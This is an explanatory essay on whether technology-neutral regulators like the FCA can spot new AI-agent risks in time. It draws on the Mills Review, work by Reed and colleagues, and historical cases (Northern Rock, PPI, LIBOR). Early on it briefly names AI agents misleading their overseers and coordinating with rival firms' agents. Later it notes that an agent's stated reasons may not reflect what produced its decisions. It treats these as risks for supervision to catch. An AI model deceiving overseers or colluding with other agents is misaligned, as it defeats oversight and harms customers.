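# Can technology-neutral regulators detect qualitatively new AI risks in time?

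## What is technology-neutral regulation, and how does it learn of harm?

Technology-neutral regulation applies the same rules to an activity whatever technology a firm uses to carry it out. A bank owes a loan applicant the same fair treatment whether a clerk, a scorecard or a machine-learning model makes the decision. European data protection law and most of the conduct regulation of British finance are technology-neutral. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms in the United Kingdom treat customers and behave in markets, intends to govern artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. In the engagement paper for its 2026 review of AI in retail finance, the FCA confirmed that it plans no extra regulations and will rely on its existing frameworks, though the House of Commons Treasury Committee has pressed for AI-specific stress tests.

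Legislators and regulators built those frameworks for human decision-makers. An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through other systems without approval of each step. It may fail in ways that no clerk ever did, such as by misleading the people who oversee it or coordinating with the agents of rival firms. Whether a technology-neutral regulator would notice before the damage became serious depends more on who reports the problem to it, and how soon, than on the wording of its rules.

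### Neutrality, outcomes and principles

The FCA calls itself technology-neutral, outcomes-based and principles-based, often all at once, but a rule can have any one of these properties without the others. Technology neutrality concerns what a rule covers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts rules for activities and their consequences with rules for specific technical implementations. Under outcomes-based supervision, the supervisor judges a firm by the results it produces for customers and markets, not by whether it followed set steps. Principles-based regulation sets broad standards, such as treating customers fairly, instead of detailed instructions.

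Actual rules combine these properties in almost every way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares several British and European regimes, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, and most of the examples below come from it.

| Rule | Reach | What the supervisor judges | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, article 5: process personal data lawfully and fairly | Any technology | Result | Broad |
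| FCA: act in good faith towards customers | Any technology | Conduct | Broad |
| A ceiling on radio interference | Any radio technology | Result | Precise |
| FCA outsourcing rules: secure disclosure, cooperation and access from suppliers | Any technology | Steps | Detailed |
| EU AI Act, article 26: follow instructions, oversee, monitor, keep logs | AI only | Mostly steps | Mixed |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, section 2: match a careful and competent human driver for safety | Automated vehicles only | Result | Broad |

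The outsourcing rules are the clearest example of rules that are technology-neutral but still prescriptive. A firm must secure the same terms from its supplier whether the supplier runs a call centre or a cloud platform, and those terms amount to a checklist. The Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, covers a single technology but sets a result and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The interference ceiling, an example from Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, shows that a rule can set an outcome without being a broad principle, since engineers can measure compliance with the ceiling precisely.

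Regulators also apply outcome rules less strictly than the wording suggests. The duties in article 5 of the GDPR look absolute, but Reed and colleagues observe that regulators are more lenient with firms that followed official guidance, and that even good governance can only reduce risk. In practice, regulators require something like due diligence, which is more than reasonable care but less than a guarantee.

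### From electronic commerce to recital 15

Technology neutrality became a policy slogan as the internet became commercial. In July 1997, the White House's Framework for Global Electronic Commerce warned that attempts to regulate online business were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if they singled out a technology. It favored case-by-case monitoring of electronic payment experiments over prescriptive rules. The following year, the United States and Japan issued a joint statement backing legal structures that would support a variety of methods for authenticating electronic documents, so that no single kind of digital signature would become the legal standard (reproduced in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1998).

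The EU wrote technology neutrality into its telecommunications law in 2002 and extended it to radio spectrum licences in 2009. The Americans had worried that rules would become outdated, but the GDPR, adopted in 2016, justifies neutrality as a way to stop firms from evading the rules. Recital 15 states that the protection of people "should not depend on the techniques used", because otherwise there would be a serious risk of circumvention (GDPR.eu, *Recital 15 Technology neutrality*).

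Scholars had meanwhile grown skeptical of the slogan. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treated it as advice to legislators that involves a trade-off, since an abstract statute lasts longer but may leave people unsure what it requires of a particular technology. Koops proposed layering abstract rules over concrete ones and evaluating both periodically. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complained that advocates used the term "in a number of divergent senses" and asked whether neutrality achieved what legislators wanted. Maxwell and Bourreau later distinguished three senses. "Neutral" may describe a standard that states a result and leaves the means open (the same idea as outcome focus), a policy of not picking technological winners, or a rule that applies whatever the technology, which is the sense used here.

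Almada finds in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation* that neutral rules, whatever their aim, all delegate the question of whether and how the technical details matter. This account is the most useful here because it shows who has to notice those details. A legislator who writes a neutral rule has not examined the technology and does not need to. Examining it falls first to the firm and then to the supervisor, and the technology goes unexamined if neither does so.

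### Why not write detailed rules?

The main argument for technology-neutral regulation is that prescriptive rules quickly become outdated. A rule that names a technical solution reflects only what the regulator knew when drafting it. Maxwell and Bourreau add that such a rule can also lock out better solutions and encourage strong firms to lobby for their own. Reed and colleagues point out, for example, that generative systems that produce deepfakes already do not fit neatly into the AI Act's high-risk categories, so the Act's heaviest duties do not apply to them. Specific rules also encourage evasion. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* uses the EU's law on genetically modified organisms as its example, and borrows legal scholar Dan Burk's phrase "perverse innovations" for products that comply with the letter of a rule while escaping its purpose.

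General rules can keep working as technology changes. Leenes, a professor of regulation at Tilburg University, recalls in an editorial how the Dutch Supreme Court extended an old provision on theft to electricity, reasoning that electricity, like other assets, has value and that people can control and transfer it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws the strongest conclusion from this adaptability, arguing that because forecasts of technology are so unreliable, legislatures should hold back and let judges adapt the law case by case.

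That argument overlooks that a judge can adapt the law only to a case that reaches the court, which happens only after somebody has noticed a harm and traced it to whoever is responsible. Outcome-focused supervision has a similar limit, because a supervisor who judges by results must first see them. Maxwell and Bourreau, who on balance favour standards that state results, concede that such standards cost more to verify and may be unsuitable where verification is hard and the danger great, as in nuclear power. It is easier for an inspector to check that a valve is in place than that a plant is safe.

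### The FCA's version

The FCA is a good running example because it has stated the case for technology-neutral regulation plainly. In *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills (2026) told an audience of technology firms that the authority would stay "outcomes-based and technology-neutral" because this lets both the regulator and firms adapt faster than detailed rules would. Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that "legislation will never keep up," though he allowed that some areas would still need detailed rules.

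Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since 31 July 2023 according to Professional Adviser, requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must also avoid causing *foreseeable* harm, according to the FCA's *About the Consumer Duty*. That standard is hard to apply to a risk nobody has met before. The Duty also doesn't promise each customer a good result. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Why a new Consumer Duty?* notes that a firm can comply without protecting customers from risks inherent in a product, such as investment losses.

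The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior staff personally responsible for what happens in their part of the firm. They must take "reasonable steps" to prevent a breach, but Mills has left open what that means for a model that updates weekly.

The regulatory perimeter is the boundary between the activities and firms a regulator may supervise and those it may not. HM Treasury (2026) defines it by the financial activities for which a firm needs the FCA's authorisation. Government and Parliament, not the FCA, set the perimeter, and a technology-neutral rule applies only to activities inside it. The FCA's March 2026 perimeter report lists general-purpose chatbots as outside it. A chatbot that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls within the perimeter. A consumer who asks ChatGPT or Claude for financial advice is not receiving regulated advice, and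 has no access to the Financial Ombudsman if following the answer leads to heavy losses.

### How trouble reaches the regulator

The FCA mostly supervises firms one by one, relying largely on each firm's own reports and on periodic reviews. Reed and colleagues describe current oversight in all the regimes they studied as mainly retrospective, with the firm supplying both the information and the analysis. The first question about any channel is therefore who must notice what before anyone can send a message through it.

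The FCA learns most from firms' own notifications and returns. A firm must tell the FCA anything the regulator would reasonably expect to hear about, so an employee must first notice that something is wrong and then recognise it as reportable. Regular returns require less judgment, but they contain only the figures the regulator thought to request. Rathi reports that 98% of the operational incidents that firms notified in the previous year concerned technology or cyber security. This figure shows that firms do report outages and intrusions, which are easy to notice, but it provides no evidence about systems that treat customers badly while running without interruption.

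Firms also have reasons not to look for harm. A firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues argue that close monitoring gives a firm evidence against itself and a duty to act on it. Regulators create an opposing incentive by promising credit to firms that report themselves, as the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, does in its enforcement policy. But a firm can earn this credit only if it already knows of something to report.

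Customers complain only if they notice a loss, connect it with the firm, and think a complaint is worth the trouble. An unexpected fee easily meets these conditions, but a price ten per cent higher than a neighbour's does not, because the customer never sees the neighbour's bill.

In securities markets, brokers and trading venues must report orders and transactions that they reasonably suspect of insider dealing or manipulation. To do this, a surveillance team, or software it has tuned, must spot a pattern that resembles a known abuse. The FCA also runs its own searches. It takes in a billion rows of market data a day and, according to Rathi, is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up the search. More data makes known patterns faster to find, but helps much less with patterns that nobody has described.

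Whistleblowers can report problems that no reporting form covers. But to do so, an employee must understand what the firm is doing, see that it is wrong, have some proof and be willing to risk their career.

The regulator initiates reviews, so it must already have a suspicion or at least a theme. The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes skilled person reviews, in which an outside expert examines a firm and reports to the FCA, as a means of escalation where serious or persistent problems remain. A multi-firm review, such as the consolidation review announced in the FCA's *Regulatory fees and levies* bulletin, compares many firms on one topic and can reveal what no single firm sees, but someone at the FCA must first pick the topic. Surveys have the same limit, and they also depend on the firm knowing the answer. The Bank of England's 2024 finding that three quarters of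 financial firms used AI, which Mills cites, measures adoption and not whether those systems were failing.

Journalists and academics have no right to inspect firms' records, so they must find patterns of harm in public data or in the accounts of victims. Because they do not have to use the regulator's categories, they are more likely than most to describe a kind of failure that has no name yet, but the regulator has no duty to read their work.

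### What is "new", and what is "in time"?

A risk is qualitatively new if it is a way of failing that existing reports, tests and legal categories do not cover. An increase in a known failure does not count, however large. If complaints about hidden charges treble, the complaints return will show it because it has a line for charges. Bad financial guidance from a general-purpose chatbot comes closer to qualifying, because there is no authorised firm to file a return and no ombudsman to receive the complaint, so official figures can stay the same while people lose money. Whether a risk is new in this sense depends on the instruments of supervision, not on how novel the technology is. Existing reports may pick up a familiar mistake by a new machine at once, yet have no category for a failure caused by a simple program.

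"In time" needs a clock. Let D, the detection lag, be the time from the first occurrence of a problem to its recognition by the responsible authority. Let R, the response lag, be the time from that recognition to a measure that stops or limits the harm. Let H be the time from first occurrence to serious harm. Then detection is in time only if

D + R < H.

The inequality leaves detection a budget of H − R, and the budget can be negative.

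Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer's pricing system starts adding a small unjustified surcharge for elderly customers, and that the total overcharge becomes serious after 60 months. The FCA recognises the problem after 30 months, through complaints and a newspaper article, and takes another 18 to investigate and impose a remedy. The remedy therefore arrives after 48 months, a year before the harm becomes serious. If the investigation and remedy had taken 36 months, the remedy would have arrived after 66 months, and detecting the problem at 30 months would have been too late.

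Now suppose that payment agents at several banks start to misdirect transfers, and that losses become serious after 6 hours. The first bank reports the fault after 16 hours, and the FCA secures a halt 8 hours later, 24 hours after the fault began. Better detection alone would not have prevented serious losses, because the FCA would have needed 8 hours to respond even if it had known from the first minute. Only a measure prepared in advance, such as an automatic cut-off that acts within minutes of an alarm, makes the response time R short enough for earlier detection to help. Such measures are needed if AI harms can grow "in hours, not months", as Mills warns.

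For this test, recognition means that the authority treats the matter as a problem that calls for action, so an unread email about it does not count. The response is the first measure that limits the harm, which may come long before a statute. Buy Now Pay Later, a form of short-term instalment credit, took about six years to enter the FCA's perimeter, but Rathi insists that the authority intervened sooner. The harm must also be serious, because a test that a regulator could fail over any loss would be uninformative. In the FCA's annual report, its chair, Ashley Alder, rejects zero risk as a benchmark because it would suppress useful activity.

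A case history therefore has to record when the problem began, who first noticed it, when the authority recognised it and when the harm stopped. But cases with a full record are a skewed sample. The FCA says that its supervisors try to help firms put things right before harm occurs. When they succeed, there is usually no inquiry, compensation scheme or book, and nobody learns what H would have been. If H has a date, serious harm has already occurred and the regulator was by definition too late. If supervisors quietly corrected 90 problems out of 100 and the other 10 became scandals, a historian who studied only the scandals would find a failure rate of 100%. Past cases can show how regulators learned of problems and where the delays occurred, but not how often regulators fail. Harms that no authority has yet recognised are also missing from the record, and their detection lags are still growing.

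## Which of its assumptions do AI agents break?

Most channels that alert regulators to problems start with someone at a firm who understands what the firm is doing. Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and five postgraduate researchers argue that AI agents weaken that understanding. They find that regulation of data protection, online platforms and finance rests on the same three assumptions: firms can foresee and control the risks of their activities, including those of the technology they buy; humans make the decisions, so other humans can tell whether a decision was competent; and firms can explain what went wrong. Their argument is legal analysis without measurements, so it shows where supervision could fail but not how often it does. Microsoft, which sells AI to regulated firms, funded the research, though the proposals would bring suppliers under more regulation.

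### Foresight and control

An agent may use other agents and outside tools and change its plan as new information arrives, so its behaviour can drift after the firm has tested it. A bank that uses an agent to handle late payments has approved the agent's goal and permissions, but not the message it writes to a bereaved customer, which the bank's staff may never read.

Firms are supposed to manage such risks in four steps: identify them, build safeguards, monitor for failures and correct what goes wrong. The later steps depend on the first. If a firm cannot list the ways an agent might fail, Reed and colleagues write, devising safeguards and monitoring is "largely a matter of informed guesswork". Treating the agent as a human representative or a faulty machine does not help much either, because the law does not hold a firm responsible for everything that either of them does. Responsibility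 depends on what the firm could foresee and which precautions it took, so a failure that nobody could foresee is hard to prevent or punish.

The AI supply chain makes this worse by dividing knowledge of the system among companies. A developer trains a general model and learns its limitations, but does not know that a bank will use it to assess mortgages. A deployer, often a smaller and less technically capable company, adapts the model for a sector. The bank knows its customers but inherits weaknesses that nobody has told it about. Commercial confidentiality stops the companies from sharing much of this knowledge. The bank could demand disclosure by contract, but only if it knew what to ask for. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so no supplier has anything to disclose.

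The FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it, as Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. It also expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls those risks need. That is a reasonable demand, but a bank cannot meet it for a risk that its supplier has kept secret or never found.

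Firms can still restrict what an agent is able to do. Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough and that firms must limit its scope by technical means. The FCA also wants clear limits on agents, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). A cap on payments works even if nobody can predict why the agent would try to exceed it. Such limits do little, however, when the harm comes from something the agent is permitted to do, such as turning down a loan.

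### Judging competence and explaining failure

A regulator can demand "reasonable care" without defining it because people recognise competence in other people. Doctors assess other doctors, and judges imagine themselves in the defendant's position. Nobody can judge a language model in these ways. Reed and colleagues suggest, as an interim standard, that an AI system should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. A regulator could measure this directly for tasks such as reading medical scans, but for most other tasks it would rely on the opinion of human peers.

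This standard suits single decisions better than patterns. Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly refuse 500 of 10,000 applicants, and an agent also wrongly refuses 500. The officers' mistakes are scattered, because each officer has different habits and bad days. The agent's mistakes might all fall within a single group of 600 applicants. A reviewer who samples individual files would rate the officers and the agent equally.

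Reed and colleagues add that agents are less predictable than employees. Agents imitate causal reasoning and may act on a mere correlation. An agent from an outside supplier may also accept more or less risk than the firm using it would, and the firm cannot easily see or correct the difference.

Explanations help a regulator learn from incidents. If clerks at one lender misread a form, the FCA can tell every lender to redesign the form. An agent will also give a reason when asked, but that reason may have no connection with what produced the decision. And since an agent may act differently the next time, a regulator can infer little from one breach about whether the same service, or a similar one, will repeat it. Of the three assumptions, this one makes qualitatively new risks hardest to detect when it fails, because a regulator may receive reports of twenty separate errors and still not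 learn that they are all of the same kind.

### How absolute duties soften

Outcome duties seem to avoid all this, since the firm either treated its customers fairly or did not. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. It tried to escape such a duty by arguing that no human had chosen to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority dismissed the argument, because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

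Guidance and governance reviews nevertheless bring these duties closer to a duty of due diligence. A firm that followed the guidance may only have to correct its future conduct, and regulators find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues wrote that work on guidance for autonomous AI was still at the research or consultation stage. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published that October, gives examples of good and poor practice. Firms had asked for clarity and will benefit from it, but they can also cite the examples in their defence when an outcome is bad.

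For detection, the softening means the supervisor goes back to examining process. It reads the risk assessment to see whether the firm behaved sensibly, but the people who wrote that assessment did not foresee the failure.

A firm has more reason to avoid looking for problems when a single finding could be used as evidence against it under several sets of rules. Reed and colleagues note that bias found through FCA-required monitoring could be evidence of breaches of FCA rules, the GDPR and the EU's AI Act at once.

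A little arithmetic shows how strong this incentive might be. Suppose that an agent has a hidden bias. Let *p* be the chance that an outsider discovers it, *L* the cost to the firm if that happens, *M* the cost of monitoring and *S* the cost of settling what the monitoring finds. A firm that cares only about money, and whose monitoring is sure to find the bias, will look if

M + S < pL.

With invented figures of £0.3 million for *M*, £3 million for *S* and £20 million for *L*, looking costs £3.3 million. If *p* is 10%, ignorance costs an average of £2 million, so the firm saves money by not looking. Monitoring saves money only when *p* is above 16.5%. Regulators can strengthen the case for monitoring with heavier penalties, or with credit for firms that report themselves, which lowers *S*. They can also make failure to monitor a breach in itself. Many managers would look anyway, out of decency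 or fear for the firm's reputation, and Reed and colleagues have no data on how many firms prefer ignorance. But the calculation shows that liability's power to deter depends on somebody else's ability to detect the problem.

### Five roles for the human

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), usually called the Mills Review, drew on 140 written submissions and reached a more reassuring conclusion than Reed and colleagues did. It arranges uses of AI along a spectrum of autonomy, by what they leave for the human to do, and rates the main parts of the British framework at each point.

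| Role of the human | Example | Senior Managers Regime and Consumer Duty | Regulatory perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI explains the features of an account | Operate effectively | Operates effectively |
| Collaborator | Human and AI compare savings products together | Operate effectively | Increasing complexity |
| Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Operate effectively | Emerging pressure |
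| Approver | AI prepares a transfer and the human authorises it | Increasing complexity | Pressure point |
| Observer | AI acts within agreed limits and keeps a log | Pressure point | Possible mismatch |

The overall framework "remains sound", in the review's words, and the rules on accountability and customer outcomes come under strain only in the last two roles. When the human is an observer, a senior manager would probably struggle to show meaningful control. One-off consent may not be enough for a system that makes thousands of small decisions. The regulatory perimeter comes under strain in earlier roles, because a chatbot can influence what people buy long before it acts for them. Operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep essential services running, becomes more complex even in the operator role, because many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

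The middle of the spectrum is less settled than the table suggests, because the review describes the consultant role in two ways. In its summary, the AI is the consultant and makes recommendations, while a human decides. In a later chapter, the AI leads and consults a human for guidance. The rating "operates effectively" applies to the first version. If firms adopt the second, the strain on accountability could begin one role earlier.

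Mills reports that respondents did not ask for a different system and that no firm wanted to change the accountability model for senior managers. This is good evidence that firms find the rules workable, but weak evidence that the rules would reveal an unfamiliar failure, because firms cannot learn that from complying with them. The verdict also fits current practice better than the future it is meant to cover. More than half of the firms in a 2026 industry survey were piloting or deploying agents, but mostly for limited tasks and with human oversight.

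The review is far less reassuring about detection. It says that the framework was designed for services in which people made and approved the decisions, and that "AI changes this". Problems may spread to several firms and large numbers of consumers before anyone detects them, and a supervisor who examines firms one at a time would miss some of them. The review therefore recommends that the FCA build its own AI-enabled supervisory model.

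Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had been blunter about technology-agnostic rules shortly before. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a central banking conference on 30 June, Breeden said, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Breeden added that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be needed.

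Mills and Breeden are closer than they sound, since Mills also wants the rules to adapt and Breeden did not call for replacing them. But Mills asked mainly whether the principles still fit, while Breeden, whose concern was financial stability, asked whether the system could observe and contain what agents do in markets. Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches. Even if the principles fit well, the system could still observe very little of what agents do.

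### If only the outcome counts

Defenders of the existing approach have a good answer to Reed and colleagues, which is that a rule about outcomes applies whatever the cause. If a bank overcharges a customer, it owes a refund whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent made the error. Firms have also never been able to predict their staff completely. A bank cannot inspect the mind of a loan officer, who may give plausible reasons for a prejudiced decision, but regulators have always held the bank responsible. Banks responded with training, limits on authority and spot checks, none of which requires understanding how the loan officer thinks.

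British authorities largely share this view. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the FCA would use the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing. Four British regulators agree that existing regimes cover agents, according to Financial Institutions News. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* on the government's website favours the technology-neutral approach over new regimes for AI. Even Reed and colleagues conclude that outcomes, guidance and governance are still appropriate tools. They write that firms already accept that an employee may go rogue and will have to accept the same of AI.

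This defence succeeds as an account of liability, which settles who must pay and put matters right once somebody has shown that harm occurred. But a regulator can have perfect liability rules and still fail to detect harm as it occurs. Liability does encourage firms to look for harm, and the personal liability of senior managers probably encourages them more than a fine that the firm can treat as a business expense. However, both incentives are weak if the harm is unlikely to be found out.

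The comparison with staff also leaves out how firms learn of staff misconduct. Much of it surfaces without anyone looking for it, because a colleague overhears a telephone call, two loan officers disagree about the same applicant, or a clerk refuses to go along with a practice and complains to the regulator. A bank that replaces a hundred loan officers with one AI agent loses most of these ways of discovering misconduct. It may have better records than before, but someone now has to decide to search them.

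### A lending agent that nobody told to discriminate

An example with invented figures shows where the two views differ. A bank buys a lending agent that a specialist supplier built on another company's general-purpose model. The bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month, about 400 of them from people with several employers, such as agency nurses and supply teachers. The agent approves 60% of applications both from this group and from everyone else, while the bank's staff monitor the results as observers.

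The developer then updates the model to be more cautious about incomplete documents. The supplier has always shortened long bank statements before the model reads them, to reduce computing costs. People with several employers tend to have the longest statements. The agent now treats their shortened statements as incomplete, and its approval rate for the group falls to 30%. Each company made a sensible choice, and no one decided to refuse agency nurses.

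Eighteen months later, a union collects its members' stories and gives them to a newspaper. By then the bank has refused 2,160 people it would previously have accepted. From this point, outcome rules work much as their defenders say they do. The FCA can hold the bank responsible without first tracing the fault through the supply chain, and the bank cannot use lack of intent as an excuse. The responsible senior manager has to show that reasonable steps were taken. If the bank tested the agent before launch and followed the published guidance, its penalty may be modest, but the refused customers may still get a remedy.

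Even at this stage, the cause still matters somewhat. Unlike an overcharge, refusing a loan is often right, because a good lender turns away people who cannot repay. Whether these refusals were unfair depends on whether the applicants would have repaid, and people who never received a loan cannot show that they would have. The FCA could study similar borrowers from before the update. If the bank had suspected a problem, it could have lent to a random sample of the applicants the agent wanted to refuse and seen whether they repaid. Otherwise, the most direct evidence that the refusals were unjustified is their cause, the shortened bank statement.

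In the first month after the update, the developer sees a model that handles incomplete documents as intended. The supplier sees nothing unusual, since it has changed nothing. The bank sees its overall approval rate fall from 60% to 58.8%, which is slightly more than chance would usually produce, but a seasonal change in who applies could easily explain it. If one refused applicant in fifty complains, monthly complaints rise from 80 to about 82. Each refused applicant sees only their own refusal and cannot compare it with anyone else's. An experienced underwriter who checks a few of the files finds what look like gaps in the evidence of income and agrees with the agent. Mills warns that customers may suffer before they are aware of it, and that the source of a bias becomes harder to identify when several companies' systems contribute to one decision.

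The data needed to reveal the fault exist from the start. If the bank split its approvals by number of employers, it would see monthly approvals for this group drop from 240 to 120, when chance alone would typically move them by about ten. An analyst could do the calculation in a few minutes but would have to think of that particular split, and equality law doesn't require banks to monitor how many employers a person has.

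## Did principles-based regulation see the financial failures of the 2000s coming?

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised British finance from 2001 until 2013, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over its work on conduct. It was the best-known principles-based regulator of its time. Its rulebook was based on eleven broad Principles for Businesses, one of which required firms to treat customers fairly. Three failures during those years are documented well enough to be dated, though deciding when each began is partly a matter of judgement.

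| | Northern Rock | Payment protection insurance | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | From 1999, as the bank turned to wholesale funding | 1990s | January 2005 or earlier |
| First outside warning | April 2007, Bank of England | Late 1990s, consumer press | April 2008, financial press |
| FSA recognition | July or August 2007 | November 2005 | 2010 |
| Effective restraint | September 2007 | 2009 to 2010 | 2012 to 2013 |
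| Cost | About £28 billion in state loans, then nationalisation | About £38 billion in redress | About $9 billion in fines; customers' losses unknown |
| Who found it | Money markets | Consumer groups | Journalists, then American investigators |

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a building society, a mortgage lender owned by its members, until it became a bank in 1997. Over the next nine years its assets grew from £16 billion to £101 billion. Savers' deposits grew more slowly, falling from 63% to 22% of its funding. The bank raised most of the rest by selling bonds backed by its mortgages and by borrowing from other institutions, often for less than a year. Anyone who read its accounts could see that it had to keep finding new lenders to replace the old ones.

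Those markets froze on 9 August 2007. Five weeks later, as the Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* recounts, the BBC reported that the bank had received emergency support from the Bank of England, and the next day savers queued outside its branches in the first British bank run since Victorian times. The run stopped after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee deposits. The government nationalised the bank the following February.

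The FSA had the relevant facts. Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reports that Michael Fallon, an MP, asked its leaders why it had done nothing if it had known for two years that Northern Rock's funding model was "extreme". Hector Sants, the chief executive, replied that nobody could have foreseen such a combination of events. His answer is partly fair, since the bank's funding markets had never all closed at once before. But as Alistair Darling, the Chancellor, later observed, it was enough to ask what the bank would do if it could not borrow, and a supervisor could ask that without predicting the freeze.

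The FSA came close to asking this in July 2007, when it told the bank it was unhappy with its stress tests and wanted more work on liquidity, the ability to pay debts as they fall due. The bank's chief executive remembered the request as mainly about falling house prices. Weeks earlier, the FSA had approved a change that let the bank hold less capital, and the bank had responded with a 30% dividend increase.

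The FSA's internal auditors then examined how it had supervised Northern Rock. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008), a newspaper account of their findings, reports that supervisors held eight "close and continuous" meetings with the bank between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. None took place in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007, five of them on a single day. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each in the same part of 2007. For most of the period, Northern Rock's supervisors belonged to teams that mainly dealt with insurers.

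*Risk lessons from the FSA* (The CFO, 2008) reports that an internal FSA panel reviewed the bank in February 2006 and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three. The panel's papers met the FSA's requirements, but these did not include any developed financial analysis, so the panel could not easily see how unusual the bank's funding was. The article also reports that the supervisors kept no formal records of key meetings.

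Julia Black, then a law professor at the London School of Economics, writes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) that the FSA as an organisation believed its staff were watching the bank closely, and relied on that belief, when the monitoring was in fact remote and occasional. A warning system that people wrongly think is working may be worse than none, because they see no need to build another.

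The FSA's board accepted the criticism but added, in *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. This claim is convenient for the FSA, but it is plausible if judged from August 2007, when the authorities had a month left and no good way to close a bank. In 2004 they had noticed gaps in their ability to handle a failing institution but had not made fixing them a priority, according to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, a report by the NAO, Britain's public spending auditor. The board's claim is much weaker if judged from February 2006, when the bank still had eighteen months to find steadier funding. The response lag R in the test for timely detection was so long that regulators would have had to recognise the risk in 2005 or 2006 to act in time.

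### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered a borrower's repayments after illness or redundancy. Banks sold it with loans and credit cards, often to people who could never claim, such as some of the self-employed, and sometimes to people who did not know they had bought it. Insurers paid out a far smaller share of premiums in claims than they did on car or home insurance, which was in itself a sign that something was wrong with the product.

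The FSA became responsible for insurance sales in January 2005. That September, Citizens Advice, a debt and consumer advice charity, made a "super-complaint" to the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition and consumer authority. The law required the office to respond to such complaints from approved consumer bodies within 90 days, so officials could not ignore them. In November the FSA published its own review of PPI sales and found serious weaknesses.

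The FSA thus recognised the problem within ten months of taking charge, though the consumer magazine *Which?* had criticised PPI in the late 1990s, when no statutory regulator supervised its sale. Most of the delay came afterwards. The FSA mainly pursued firms one at a time. In May 2008, in a case Black mentions, it fined the furniture retailer Land of Leather £210,000 and its chief executive £14,000 for letting untrained staff sell PPI. Until 2009, lenders kept selling the most criticised policies, which charged the whole premium upfront and added it to the loan. Rules on how firms had to assess complaints and compensate customers took effect in December 2010, five years after the FSA's review.

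One reason such visible harm did not bring quicker action is that firms and the FSA disagreed about what a good outcome was. Black reports that firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that they had sold suitable products. The FSA answered that customers could not judge an opaque product and might be happy with an unsuitable one. PPI fits this description, because most buyers never tried to claim and so never learned that their policy was useless. Complaints became plentiful only after people had learned from publicity what to complain about.

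The remedy also did not match the problem. Nearly every large lender sold PPI and made a great deal of money from it. Fining a firm for poor training treats the harm as that firm's lapse, but a bank that stopped selling PPI on its own would have lost income to its rivals. Meanwhile, a separate investigation by the competition authorities led to a ban on selling PPI at the same time as a loan, which took effect in 2012.

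The Principles did give the FSA grounds to make firms pay compensation. The banks' trade association went to court, arguing that the FSA could not use broad principles to demand compensation from firms that had followed its detailed selling rules. In April 2011 the High Court ruled that the Principles applied alongside the rules, and the banks gave up their challenge. Redress eventually reached about £38 billion. But the Principles had not made the FSA act early, and principles applied to AI agents may likewise make firms liable for harm without helping regulators detect it in time.

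### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. It set the interest on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of banks submitted estimates of their own borrowing costs. When the dollar panel had sixteen banks, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the rest.

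A small distortion was therefore hard to notice but still profitable. Suppose that one of the middle eight banks raises its estimate by 0.02 percentage points and stays in the middle. The average rises by an eighth of that, or 0.0025 points, which no customer would notice in an interest bill. But on a $10 billion position whose rate is reset for three months, the change is worth about $62,500 to a trader who gains from a higher rate. Two cooperating banks could double that amount.

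The FSA later found that derivatives traders at Barclays made more than 250 requests for favorable submissions between January 2005 and mid-2009, some on behalf of traders at other banks. From 2007 banks also understated their borrowing costs to hide how much trouble they were in. Journalists caught this understatement first. In April 2008 *The Wall Street Journal* reported bankers' doubts about the rate, and in May it compared the submissions with the market price of insuring the same banks' debts against default. The two should have moved together but had diverged. This comparison gave the reporters an independent check on the submissions without access to any bank's records.

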